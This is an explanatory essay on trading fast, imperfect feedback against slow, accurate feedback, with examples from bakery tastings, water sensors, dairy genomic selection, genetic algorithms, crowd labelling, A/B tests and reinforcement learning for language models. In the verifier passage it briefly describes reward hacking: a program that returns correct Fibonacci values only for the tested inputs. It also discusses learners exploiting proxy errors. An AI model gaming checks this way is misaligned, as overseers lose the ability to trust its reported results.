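# Fast, imperfect feedback versus slow, accurate feedback in designing and training agents

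## What are fast and slow feedback, and why is it hard to have both?

Feedback is information about how an action turned out, which a person, an animal or a machine can use to act better next time. Some feedback arrives within seconds and takes almost no money or effort to collect. Other feedback takes years, or a week of an expert's attention, but is usually closer to what one wants to know. Anyone who trains staff, animals or computer programs has to decide how much to rely on each. The same trade-off exists in evolution, although no one there decides how to make it.

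The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes an extreme case: a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its managers make millions or billions of decisions, such as which shop to rent, where to advertise and which applicants to hire, but they get only a single yes or no at the end. If the firm fails, the cause may be the accountant, a thin research budget, a new regulation, a war somewhere or a headquarters in the wrong city, and the managers can't tell which from the bankruptcy alone. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Branwen sees no general solution to it here except brute force: many firms try many things, and good decisions end up somewhat more common among the survivors. This is slow, and expensive for the firms that fail. It also requires successful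 firms to pass on their ways to new ones, which Branwen argues they do badly.

Weekly sales give a firm faster feedback. The figures arrive every Monday for each shop and product, so a manager who rearranges a window display can look for the effect within days. But sales are only loosely related to whether the firm survives. A firm can double its sales by selling below cost, and each extra sale then brings it closer to bankruptcy.

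The true objective is what the designer, or natural selection, ultimately rewards. For the firm, it is staying in business. A slow signal measures the true objective closely but arrives late or takes a lot of resources to obtain. A considered judgement counts as a slow signal even if it takes only an afternoon. A fast signal arrives soon and takes few resources, but it measures the true objective imperfectly. Weekly sales are a fast signal. They are also a proxy, which is a quantity that somebody measures or rewards in place of the true objective.

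### Delay, noise, bias, cost and richness

Delay is the time between an action and the feedback on it. Cost is whatever else the feedback uses up, such as wages, computing or ruined firms. Richness is the amount of information in each piece of feedback. Error has two forms, noise and bias. Noise varies from one measurement to the next and averages out if the errors are independent, whereas bias repeats in the same direction and does not average out.

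Suppose a baker wants to know which of two cakes customers will enjoy more over a whole slice. The right scores, out of 100, are 72 for the plain cake and 70 for the sweet one. The baker asks people for a score after the first bite. Individual scores vary randomly around the right value, and this noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. There is also a bias, because the sugar has not yet begun to cloy, which makes scores for the sweet cake 5 points too high on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the average score ranks the plain cake first is as follows.

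| Tasters per cake | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 25 | 76% | 14% |
| 100 | 92% | 2% |

If scores are noisy but unbiased, averaging more of them reduces the error. The scatter of an average of n independent scores is σ/√n, where σ is the scatter of a single score, so four times as many tasters halve it. Averaging does not reduce a bias b. The typical error of the average is √(b² + σ²/n), which never falls below b however large n becomes. In the last column, more data make matters worse because the baker becomes more confident in the wrong cake.

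A bias that raises both cakes' scores by the same amount doesn't change which one ranks higher, so even a very inaccurate signal can be useful for choosing between them. Noise averages out only if the errors are independent. If all hundred tasters come in hungry on the same afternoon, their shared error acts like a bias for that batch, and asking a hundred more people that afternoon won't remove it.

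A baker who keeps adjusting the recipe to please first-bite tasters will find that more sugar always helps. The tasters' bias toward sugar is an exploitable error, one that a learner can trigger to get reward. Exploiting it can lead to overoptimisation, in which the learner pursues a proxy so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines an agent's policy as the rule it uses to select actions, a function that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In current systems, the policy is often a neural network. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

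Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a thermostat as the simplest example. The situation is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and learns, through many rounds of trial and error, to heat the room when it is cold.

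The thermostat gets its reward almost at once. In most games the reward that matters comes at the end, so a program that learns from it has the bankrupt firm's problem on a smaller scale. Branwen quotes Andrej Karpathy's account of a network that learned the video game Pong from wins and losses. The network plays 100 games of 200 frames each, deciding in every frame whether to move up or down, for a total of 20,000 decisions. If it wins 12 games, training makes all 2,400 moves from those games slightly more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games slightly less likely. A perfect return at frame 50 counts as a mistake if the network misses the ball at frame 150. But a good return slightly raises the chance of winning, so over thousands of games training makes it more likely more often than less likely. After three nights on a laptop and roughly 200,000 games, the network played slightly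 better than the computer opponent.

The final score therefore shows exactly who won but is an extremely noisy measure of how good any single move was. Karpathy didn't test another signal, so the experiment shows only that an agent can learn despite that much noise. Branwen cites a 2017 comparison on Atari games in which an evolutionary method that didn't try to credit individual moves needed three to ten times as many samples as refined versions of Karpathy's method. This ratio measures only the amount of play, not time or money.

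Language models get their scores in a similar way. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of writing, and use reinforcement learning later. As Lambert describes it, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer counts as one action. The model writes several answers, each receives a score, and training shifts the network towards the answers that scored well. To produce the scores, developers can start by having people choose the better of two answers. They then usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts these choices, and use its output as the reward. For questions with a checkable result, they can instead use a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong during training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes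 this as replacing the reward model's score with a function that equals 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Lambert's examples are the sum of the primes below 20, which must be 77, and a short program for Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

Reward models and verifiers both give fast signals, but both make mistakes. Lambert calls the reward in preference training "at best a proxy objective". A false positive is a wrong answer marked right, such as a program that passes the tests by returning the right Fibonacci number for those three inputs and nonsense for every other. A false negative is a right answer marked wrong, for instance because the model wrote 77 in a form that the marking program failed to recognise. Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates by subtracting the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers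 from the rate at which it accepts right ones. A verifier that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.75, and a coin toss has a J of 0.

Verdicts like these also carry little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the average is lower. When a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.08 at p = 0.01. Likewise, in a trade where one firm in a hundred goes bankrupt each year, surviving another year provides little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token through most of its initial training on text.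 In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, it gets at most one bit after 10,000 tokens or more, and on tasks that take a million tokens it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. A post by the Dwarkesh Podcast identifies two causes. Long attempts mean fewer samples for the same computation, and each sample also carries fewer bits for most of the training.

These estimates compare the two kinds of training at roughly equal computation, but they compare upper limits on information rather than results, as the Oxford Martin essay acknowledges. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and a bit about whether a task succeeded may be far more useful than a bit about the exact wording of an online comment. Reinforcement learning has, after all, worked very well on the tasks that laboratories chose for it.

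### Why accuracy tends to take time

Some feedback is slow because the consequences take time to happen. A diner knows immediately how the fish tastes but finds out the next day whether it was spoiled. Reproductive success is even slower. Branwen describes it as a signal that an organism gets at most a few times in its life. A bigger budget can't shorten this kind of delay. The only way to get feedback sooner is to use a proxy, an earlier sign of the real consequence.

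Evidence also takes time to gather, though money can sometimes shorten the wait. The baker can serve a hundred tasters in one afternoon or one a day for a hundred days, and the average is equally precise. A firm with only one set of accounts, or a patient with only one body, must wait for measurements to come in one after another, and what they measure may change in the meantime. Sugrue, Corrado and colleagues, who analysed primates foraging under shifting conditions, point out that fast learning lets an animal react to sudden changes but causes large fluctuations. An animal that averages over a long period has a steadier estimate, but part of it reflects conditions that no longer hold.

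Then there is the time a judge spends thinking or looking. Psychologists commonly model a simple perceptual choice as the accumulation of evidence for each option until one of them reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives fast answers with many errors, and a high one gives slow, accurate answers. Medical Xpress (2023), reporting on an experiment with rats, explains that every level of difficulty has its own best threshold, the one that earns the most reward per unit of time. Over half of the trained rats reached it. This is a comparison at equal time, since a slow answer has to pay for the other answers the rat could have given meanwhile. (How much accuracy a given delay is worth is a question with an arithmetic of its own.)

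The best threshold may be different for a beginner. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, a study of the same task, used a neural network and a mathematical model to analyze early learning, when error rates are high. At that stage, quick answers bring the most reward per minute, but they slow learning because the animal sees each stimulus only briefly. Answering slowly at first can earn more reward over the whole period of work, which would explain the rats' behavior. Both findings concern how long an animal looks before it answers. A person who rates an essay or a proof also gathers evidence before giving a verdict, but these findings don't establish how long that person should take.

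### Exceptions, and some pairs to keep in mind

Faster feedback therefore tends to be less accurate, but some signals are both fast and accurate, and in those cases there is no trade-off. An archer sees where the arrow lands a second or two after letting go, a thermostat reads the temperature from its thermometer, and a program can check a sum in less time than it takes a person to read it.

Other signals are slow but still poor, and these do more harm because people tend to trust a verdict that took a long time to arrive. Branwen contrasts farming with traditional medicine. Harvests come regularly, matter enormously to farmers and depend fairly directly on what the farmers did, so farming practices improved, though far less than they could have. A sick person may recover days or weeks after taking a remedy, but many would have recovered anyway, and a placebo can produce some of the effect.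 Branwen argues that centuries of such feedback produced hardly any remedies that work, beyond simple cases like setting a broken bone. That judgement of traditional medicine is sweeping, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Waiting gives a consequence time to appear but doesn't show what caused it. Even bankruptcy doesn't prove that a firm was badly run, since a war or a change in the law can cause it.

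Most cases of interest lie in between, with a usable fast signal on one side and a better, later one on the other.

| Fast signal | Slow signal | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of a food | Reproductive success | Sweet food can be bad for health |
| Unit test | A program's behaviour in use | Users supply inputs that no test covers |
| Thumbs-up on an answer | Considered review | A confident mistake pleases until somebody checks it |
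| Weekly sales | Solvency | Selling below cost raises sales and drains cash |
| Points during a team game | Winning the match | A player can pile up points while the team loses |
| Number of daily users | Profit | A free service can attract people who never pay |

The last two pairs come from Branwen, who uses them to argue for nesting the signals, so that the agent learns mostly from the fast signal and the slow signal corrects the fast one.

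Fast and slow are relative terms. Profit is a slower signal than a count of daily users but a faster one than solvency, and a week-long review is fast compared with waiting ten years to see whether the advice was sound. Slow signals can also be wrong. An audit checks a sample of the fast signal's results against the slow signal, so it can miss errors that both share. If a reviewer shares users' preference for confident answers, the reviewer will approve the same mistakes that users gave a thumbs-up, and the audit will show close agreement even though both signals are wrong.

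## How much accuracy is a faster signal worth?

A fast signal gives more readings in the same time, so averaging may win back what each reading lacks in accuracy. The formula for the baker's tasters shows how far this goes, once days replace tasters. Suppose a signal gives k readings a day, each with standard deviation σ and all with the same bias b. After T days, if the errors are otherwise independent,

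expected squared error = σ²/(kT) + b².

Only the first term shrinks as the days pass.

A water company wants to know the level of a contaminant in a reservoir. A sensor takes a reading every hour with a standard deviation of 3 units, and reads 0.4 units too high on average. A laboratory analyses one sample a day with a standard deviation of 1 unit and no bias. If the company averages the results over T days, the expected squared error is 9/(24T) + 0.4², or 0.375/T + 0.16, for the sensor and 1/T for the laboratory.

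| Days | Sensor | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3.9 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The sensor has the smaller error until about 3.9 days, when 0.625/T equals 0.16, and the laboratory does after that. A company should trust the sensor when it must decide tomorrow whether to close an intake, and the laboratory when it is writing its annual report.

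The crossing point depends strongly on the bias, because the formula squares it. If the sensor read only 0.2 too high, it would remain the better signal for 15.6 days. If it read 0.8 too high, it would be better for only about a day, until the first laboratory result arrived. With no bias, it would remain better indefinitely, and its readings could be √24 (nearly five) times as scattered as the laboratory's before the two signals became equally good.

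All this assumes the level in the reservoir stays the same. If it changes every few days, old readings soon stop applying, as they do for a foraging animal, and the level may never stay steady for the four days the laboratory needs to become more accurate than the sensor.

### Errors that readings share

Independent errors are a strong assumption for 24 readings a day from one instrument. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n readings is

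σ²(1 − ρ)/n + ρσ².

The variance doesn't fall below ρσ², however large n becomes. For the sensor, a correlation of just 0.02 sets a floor of 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 from the bias. An unbiased sensor with this correlation would lose its lead after 3.5 days.

Such a correlation can come from calibration. If each sensor leaves the factory with a small random error, with a standard deviation of 0.42, every reading from that sensor shares the error. Using ten sensors from different batches would cut the floor to a tenth. A disturbance that lasts a day, such as a storm, does less harm. It affects all of that day's readings, but the next day's disturbance is different, so the average still improves with the number of days.

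### Errors that options share

Often the company only needs to know which of two filters leaves the water cleaner. If the sensor reads 0.4 too high for both filters, the bias cancels in the difference between their averages. The squared error of that difference is then 0.75/T for the sensor and 2/T for the laboratory, so the sensor is better however long the test lasts.

Bias does harm only when it differs between the options. Suppose the sensor reads 0.4 too high behind one filter and 0.1 too high behind the other, perhaps because one filter releases a mineral that affects it. The difference is 0.3, and the sensor's lead lasts about 14 days. If it read 0.4 too high behind one and 0.4 too low behind the other, the difference would be 0.8 and the lead would last only two days.

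Even then the company may choose correctly. If one filter is really better by one unit, a bias of 0.3 makes the gap look larger or smaller but can't reverse it, and with enough sensor readings the company will pick the right filter. The baker's bias of 5 points was large enough to reverse the real difference of 2.

### Choosing again and again

The water company measures for a while and then decides. A cattle breeder chooses the best animals as parents, measures their offspring, chooses among those, and so on for decades. A slow signal costs the breeder more, because every round has to wait for it. Breeders calculate the effect with the breeder's equation:

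gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / generation interval.

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen animals' average estimate exceeds the average for all candidates. It is about 1.40 when the breeder keeps the best 20% and 2.06 when the breeder keeps the best 5%. Accuracy is the correlation between the estimates and the animals' true breeding values, meaning the worth of the genes they can pass on. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of those true values. The generation interval is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born.

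Accuracy appears as a multiplier because some of the chosen animals are worse than their estimates. If the accuracy is 0.6, parents whose estimates are 1.40 standard deviations above average have true values only 0.84 standard deviations above average.

In a hypothetical herd, the genetic spread is 500 kg of milk a year and the breeder keeps the best 20%, which gives a selection intensity of 1.40. A careful test has an accuracy of 0.9 and leads to a generation interval of six years. Each generation gains 1.40 × 0.9 × 500 = 630 kg, or 105 kg a year. A quick test has an accuracy of 0.6 and leads to an interval of two years. Each generation gains 420 kg, or 210 kg a year. The quick test makes more mistakes about individual animals but improves the herd twice as fast. It would break even at an accuracy of 0.3, a third of the careful test's, because its interval is a third as long.

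The equation is most reliable for one generation. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the equation, opens with a warning that the response to a single round of selection is reasonably predictable, but the response over many rounds is much less so because selection changes the genetic spread itself.

### Judging bulls by their daughters or by their DNA

Dairy breeders have tried trading accuracy for speed on a very large scale. A bull gives no milk, so for decades they judged him by his daughters. *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) describes the timetable for Canadian Holsteins. When a bull was a year old, the breeding company mated him to 500 to 800 cows to get about 100 daughters with records. Those daughters had to be born, grow up, calve and finish a first period of milking, so 64 months passed between the bull's conception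 and the company's decision on whether to keep him. Testing cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars per bull, or $25 million a year for 500 bulls, and perhaps 20 of those bulls returned to service.

A DNA test gives an estimate of an animal's breeding value at birth. It reads thousands of markers, places in the genome where animals commonly differ by a single letter. According to *Genomic Selection in Irish dairy cattle breeding* (2008), a report from Ireland's cattle breeding federation (ICBF), geneticists first estimate the effect of each marker in a training set of animals that have both DNA and performance records. They then use these effects to predict the breeding value of animals that have no performance records yet. Milk records therefore still supply the training data, as people's choices do for a reward model.

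Schaeffer applied the breeder's equation to both methods. Breeders select the parents of future bulls more strictly than the parents of ordinary cows, so the calculation has four groups: the fathers and mothers of bulls, and the fathers and mothers of cows.

| Parents | Intensity | Accuracy, daughters → DNA | Interval in years, daughters → DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sires of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 → 0.75 | 10 → 1 |
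| Sires of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 6 → 1 |
| Dams of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 5 → 1 |
| Dams of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 3 → 3 |

To get the yearly gain, Schaeffer multiplied intensity by accuracy in each group, added up the results and divided by the sum of the intervals. Daughter testing gives 4.68/24, or 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year, and DNA testing gives 4.55/6, or 0.758. The whole improvement comes from the shorter intervals, since with the new accuracies and the old intervals the yearly gain would have fallen to 0.19.

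An interval of one year is too short, however, because on Schaeffer's own timetable a bull that mates at 12 months is 21 months old when his calves are born. Using 1.75 years for the three faster groups reduces the advantage from 3.9 times to about 2.8 times. These figures come from a manuscript of February 2006. Schaeffer was more cautious in the journal version, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* (2006), which forecasts that genetic change would double and that the cost of proving bulls would fall by 92%. This forecast compares the methods over the same length of time and includes their costs, but it comes from a calculation rather than a trial.

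### What happened to the herds

Official DNA-based evaluations began in the United States in 2009. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, examined the first seven years of this method, called genomic selection, in US Holsteins. The generation interval for sires of bulls fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and for dams of bulls from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. Yearly gains in milk, fat and protein yields rose by roughly 50 to 100%. Schaeffer's forecast was at the upper end of that range. Yearly gains in fertility, udder health and length of productive life rose three- to fourfold.

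Those last traits have low heritability: genes account for only a small share of the differences between cows, so a cow's own record is a poor guide to her genes. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* suggests that the extra accuracy of DNA-based estimates may matter most for such traits, where older methods made slow progress. A young animal's DNA-based estimate is less accurate than a proven bull's, but much more accurate than a guess from its pedigree.

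CDN's *Average Gain in LPI and Pro$ Reliability Due to Genomics* (2016) reports reliability, which is accuracy squared, for two Canadian indexes of overall merit. Young Holsteins with DNA tests had average reliabilities of 69 to 74% (accuracies of 0.83 to 0.86), against 36 to 41% (0.60 to 0.64) from conventional information alone. Bulls with a first group of milking daughters had 88% (0.94). Choosing young animals by DNA was therefore about a tenth less accurate than waiting for daughters' records, a much smaller loss than Schaeffer had allowed for in sires of bulls.

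US breeders measure a cow's overall merit by net merit, an estimate in dollars of her lifetime profit. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the net merit of marketed Holstein bulls rose by $13 a year in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009 and $85 from 2011. They attribute the last doubling mainly to the generation interval being halved. But the rate had already tripled before DNA-based selection took over, so some of the later increase might have happened anyway.

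*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) lists intervals and selection differentials for the four groups of parents, which makes it possible to separate the causes. A selection differential is the amount by which the chosen parents' predicted merit exceeds the average, so it combines the three terms in the numerator of the breeder's equation. Averaging each quantity over the four groups and dividing the differential by the interval gives these results for 2006–2010 and 2011–2016.

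| Breed | Selection differential | Interval in years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | $211 → $323 | 5.3 → 3.7 | $40 → $87 |
| Jersey | $173 → $231 | 5.4 → 4.0 | $32 → $58 |
| Brown Swiss | $146 → $152 | 6.3 → 5.4 | $23 → $28 |

In Holsteins the shorter interval multiplied the yearly gain by 1.4, and the larger differential multiplied it by 1.5. Faster turnover was therefore only about half of the story, and the average interval fell by 29%, although it did halve for sires of bulls. Cheap DNA tests also let breeders screen many more animals. (How to spread a fixed budget over candidates is a problem in itself.)

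French herds came closer to a pure exchange of accuracy for speed. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that yearly gains rose by 50% in Montbéliarde bulls, 71% in Normande and 33% in Holstein, while generation intervals shrank by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2. Holsteins would have improved twice as fast if each generation had gained as much as before. Their yearly gain rose by only 33%, so the gain per generation must have fallen by about a third. Lower accuracy could explain part of that fall, but so could weaker selection or less genetic variation.

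These figures all compare gains per year, so they judge both signals over the same length of time. But they are before-and-after comparisons, and nobody ran matched herds under both methods at equal cost. Brown Swiss cattle provide a rough check, since breeders shortened the breed's generation intervals much less and saw a much smaller improvement. However, few Brown Swiss had DNA tests, which also makes predictions for the breed harder.

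### What the extra speed cost

ICBF's 2008 report warned that shorter generation intervals would raise the rate of inbreeding. Calves of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. If every generation adds the same amount of inbreeding, halving the interval doubles the amount that accumulates each year. The amount of inbreeding per unit of improvement stays the same, but it accumulates sooner, so breeders have less time to notice a problem.

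*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011, when the first offspring of DNA-selected bulls were born, to 0.15 in 2016. Inbreeding here is the share of the genome in long stretches where an animal's two copies match. The rise alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from faster selection, because inbreeding can also rise under daughter testing. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity in 5 local cattle breeds* (2026) describes an association between genomic selection and higher inbreeding rates in some internationally used breeds.

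DNA tests also help breeders limit the damage from inbreeding. A pedigree gives only the expected share of genes two relatives have in common, whereas a test measures the actual share, so breeders can avoid the matings that would cause the most inbreeding. The US evaluation body also adjusts bulls' published values for the inbreeding they are likely to cause, as CDCB's *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* explains.

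Rapid selection can also use up the genetic variation that further gains depend on. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* simulated 50 generations and found that accuracy, genetic variance and the rate of gain all fell under genomic selection. They also fell under older methods, but considerably less when animals were selected on their own performance. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* cites a study of pigs in which the heritability of some traits had halved.

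US dairy cattle seem to have plenty of room for further genetic improvement. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle after several generations*, Cole and Null estimated how good an animal could become if it combined the best gene variants already in the breed. For Holstein milk yield, their lower and upper estimates of this limit were 2.6 and 9.4 times the highest value predicted from any existing animal's DNA. They put the Holstein generation interval at 2.2 years, which implies about seven generations since 2009 and means the 50 simulated generations would take 110 years.

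A narrow target may cause trouble sooner. In the simulation in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, strong selection for one production trait made fitness worse, although nobody selected against fitness. US net merit includes fertility and health, and both improved. Accuracy in the breeder's equation has to mean accuracy about the true objective, since a very accurate estimate of milk yield alone would only take a herd in the wrong direction faster. (Errors that a learner can exploit raise a related problem.)

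The slow signal is also still necessary. In each generation, chromosomes exchange pieces, which can separate a marker from the gene it used to indicate. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that geneticists need new performance records to re-estimate the markers' effects and keep predictions accurate. According to CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics*, 71% of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds in 2021 used bulls with no milking daughters. When these bulls' daughters later produce milk, their records come too late to inform the decision to breed the bulls, but they improve the estimates for later calves.

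## Is it better to test many candidates roughly or a few carefully?

Cheap DNA tests let cattle breeders screen far more animals, but with less certainty about each one than they would have about a proven bull. Anyone with a fixed number of measurements faces a similar choice. Repeating a fast measurement on the same candidate gives a slower, more accurate result, but leaves fewer measurements for other candidates.

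Suppose the baker has 100 tasters for an afternoon and a notebook of 100 untried recipes. Each taster scores one slice, and a single score again has a standard deviation of 10 points, this time with no bias towards sugar. The baker will sell the recipe with the highest average score. If the recipes' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and r tasters try each of n recipes, the winner should beat the average recipe by

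gain = i(n) × τ/√(τ² + σ²/r) × τ.

These are intensity, accuracy and spread, the three terms in the numerator of the breeder's equation. The intensity i(n) is now the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for 5 recipes and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the gain in points for three values of τ.

| Recipes × tasters for each | τ = 15 | τ = 5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
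| 100 × 1 | 31.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 × 2 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 25 × 4 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 22.6 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 20 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

If the recipes differ a lot, the baker should try all of them once. If they are nearly alike, the baker should try only five or ten and give each to many tasters. If the differences are moderate, trying anywhere from 10 to 50 recipes gives nearly the same result.

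A rough test can find a good recipe but greatly overstate how good it is. With τ = 5 and one taster per recipe, the winning recipe will score about 28 points above average, although it is really only 5.6 points better. Most of the difference is luck, so the baker should expect later reviews to be lower than the test score.

### Noisy scores in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for a good solution by imitating breeding. Unlike the baker, who chooses once, it selects candidates in every generation. It scores a population of candidate solutions, then copies, mixes and slightly alters the better ones to make the next population. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, studied how to divide the effort in each generation between scoring candidates accurately and scoring more of them. Their theoretical analysis showed that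 less accurate scores sometimes make the search more efficient. They supported this finding with a case study in which genetic algorithms aligned digital images. One can score an alignment by comparing a sample of points in the two images, and a smaller sample takes less time but gives a noisier score.

Rough scores can work well here because candidates share parts. Suppose m candidates contain the same useful part, and the program takes r readings of each. Their average score estimates the value of that part with variance (τ² + σ²/r)/m, where τ now measures how much these candidates differ in their other parts. If the budget allows T readings in total, so that m = T/r, the variance becomes

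(rτ² + σ²)/T,

which is lowest when r = 1. A second reading of the same candidate averages out only noise, whereas a reading of a new one also averages out the effects of the other parts.

However, making new candidates may also take resources. If making each one takes a units and each reading takes b, the best number of readings per candidate is (σ/τ)√(a/b), or one if the formula gives less than that. If the noise σ is twice the spread τ and making a candidate takes nine times the resources of a reading, the program should take six readings of each candidate.

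*Dynamic Control of Genetic Algorithms in a Noisy Environment* defines the budget for a generation as the number of candidates times the number of samples taken from each, and notes that in practice people assume both numbers stay constant. Keeping them constant is probably wasteful. Early candidates usually differ a lot, like the recipes in the first column of the baker's table, but they become more alike as the search narrows, so taking repeated samples of each becomes more useful.

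Later theory shows that the effect of noisy scores depends strongly on population size. *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning* (Rattray and Shapiro, 1998) analyses selection in which each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score and β sets how strongly selection favours high scores. If every score has independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance σ², the noise multiplies every candidate's expected number of offspring by the same factor, e^(β²σ²/2). The factor cancels, so the noise has no effect in an infinite population.

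In a finite population, a few candidates with lucky scores can take over. Rattray and Shapiro found that a larger population can remove the effect of noise in the scores, but they showed this for large problems and weak selection. With strong selection, a candidate with one very lucky score can produce much of the next generation before the errors average out. Their analysis also gives a best sample size for each score, which minimises both computing time and the total number of training examples. The roughest possible scores are therefore not always the most efficient way to reach a solution.

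### One label or several

People who build image classifiers have a similar problem. They pay workers to label pictures, and because the workers make mistakes, they often have several label each picture and take a majority vote. With a fixed budget, three labels per picture means a third as many pictures.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proposed a way to learn from one label per picture. They train a classifier on the raw labels and compare each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions. Careful workers agree with the classifier more often than those who guess, so they can estimate each worker's reliability from the comparison. They then retrain the classifier, giving more weight to the reliable workers. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

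In one theoretical analysis, collecting one label per example is the best use of a large budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The analysis assumes two equally common classes and workers who all make mistakes at the same rate. The threshold comes from an upper limit on the classifier's extra error. When workers are right 90% of the time, this limit is proportional to 1.56 with one label per example and 1.93 with three, so one label is better. When they are right 70% of the time, the figures are 6.25 and 4.67, so three labels are better.

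Single labels did well even with much worse workers. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers labelling CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each worker had a 20% chance of being a perfect labeller and otherwise guessed at random, so an average label was right only about 28% of the time. With the budget fixed, their method still had the lowest error when each picture got one label. An older method, which judges workers by how often they agree with one another, improved when the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. Whether to repeat measurements therefore depends partly on how well the method can estimate each worker's reliability.

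The researchers got the same result on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, when they kept the total at 1.2 million simulated labels and varied the number per picture from one to nine. They also got it with real workers' annotations of MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes. These comparisons hold the labelling cost equal but leave out the cost of the pictures. If each picture were a medical scan that cost hundreds of dollars, a second label would be cheap by comparison, and repeat labels would be better according to the formula with a and b.

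### When a few ideas are worth more than all the rest

So far the candidates have followed a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. The answer can change if a few candidates are enormously better than the rest.

Websites compare versions of a page with A/B tests, which show each version to a random group of users. Suppose a firm has enough traffic for one test with a standard error of 0.5% in revenue. It could instead run 100 tests of different ideas, each with a hundredth of the users and a standard error of 5%. If one of the 100 ideas raises revenue by 50%, its small test will almost certainly reveal it, because the effect is ten times the standard error. If the firm ran one large test, it would have only a 1% chance of picking that idea. But if every idea changes revenue by less than 1%, the small tests are nearly useless and the firm should run the large one.

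Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out where the best strategy changes. A distribution has fat tails if very large values are much more common than on a bell curve. In the simplest case, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x falls as x^(−α), so a lower α means more very large successes and failures. In a preliminary version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), they explain why the dividing line is α = 3. A firm that runs small tests should adopt only ideas whose results are several standard errors above zero. The standard error is σ/√n for a test with n users, so the firm finds the ideas with effects above some multiple of σ/√n. Adding up the value of those ideas gives a total proportional to

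n^((α − 1)/2)

for each test. If the firm divides N users equally among I tests, then n = N/I and the value of all the tests together is proportional to I^((3 − α)/2). With α below 3, this grows as the firm runs more and smaller tests. At α = 1.5, twice as many tests of half the size find about 1.7 times as much value. At α = 5, they find half as much, because a weak result seldom gives the firm good reason to change its mind.

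The calculation holds only for small tests. In very large tests, extra users add little whatever the shape of the tails, because they mostly help decide on ideas that make almost no difference. The calculation also assumes that the average idea is slightly harmful, that the gains from different ideas add up, and that a test has no cost apart from its users. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* covers the bell-curve case with a fixed cost per experiment and a cost per user, and derives the best sample sizes.

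The 2018 version applied the theory to about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A typical test lasted a week and involved about 20 million users. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. This is a short-term measure, and firms often care more about slower ones. The estimate of α was between 1 and 2, well inside the range that favours many small tests. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that the average test was too large, and that gains would rise almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested. Bing could run 20% more tests if staff stopped rejecting ideas before any experiment. Staff judgement was a weak filter. Bing's staff had underappreciated one change that raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

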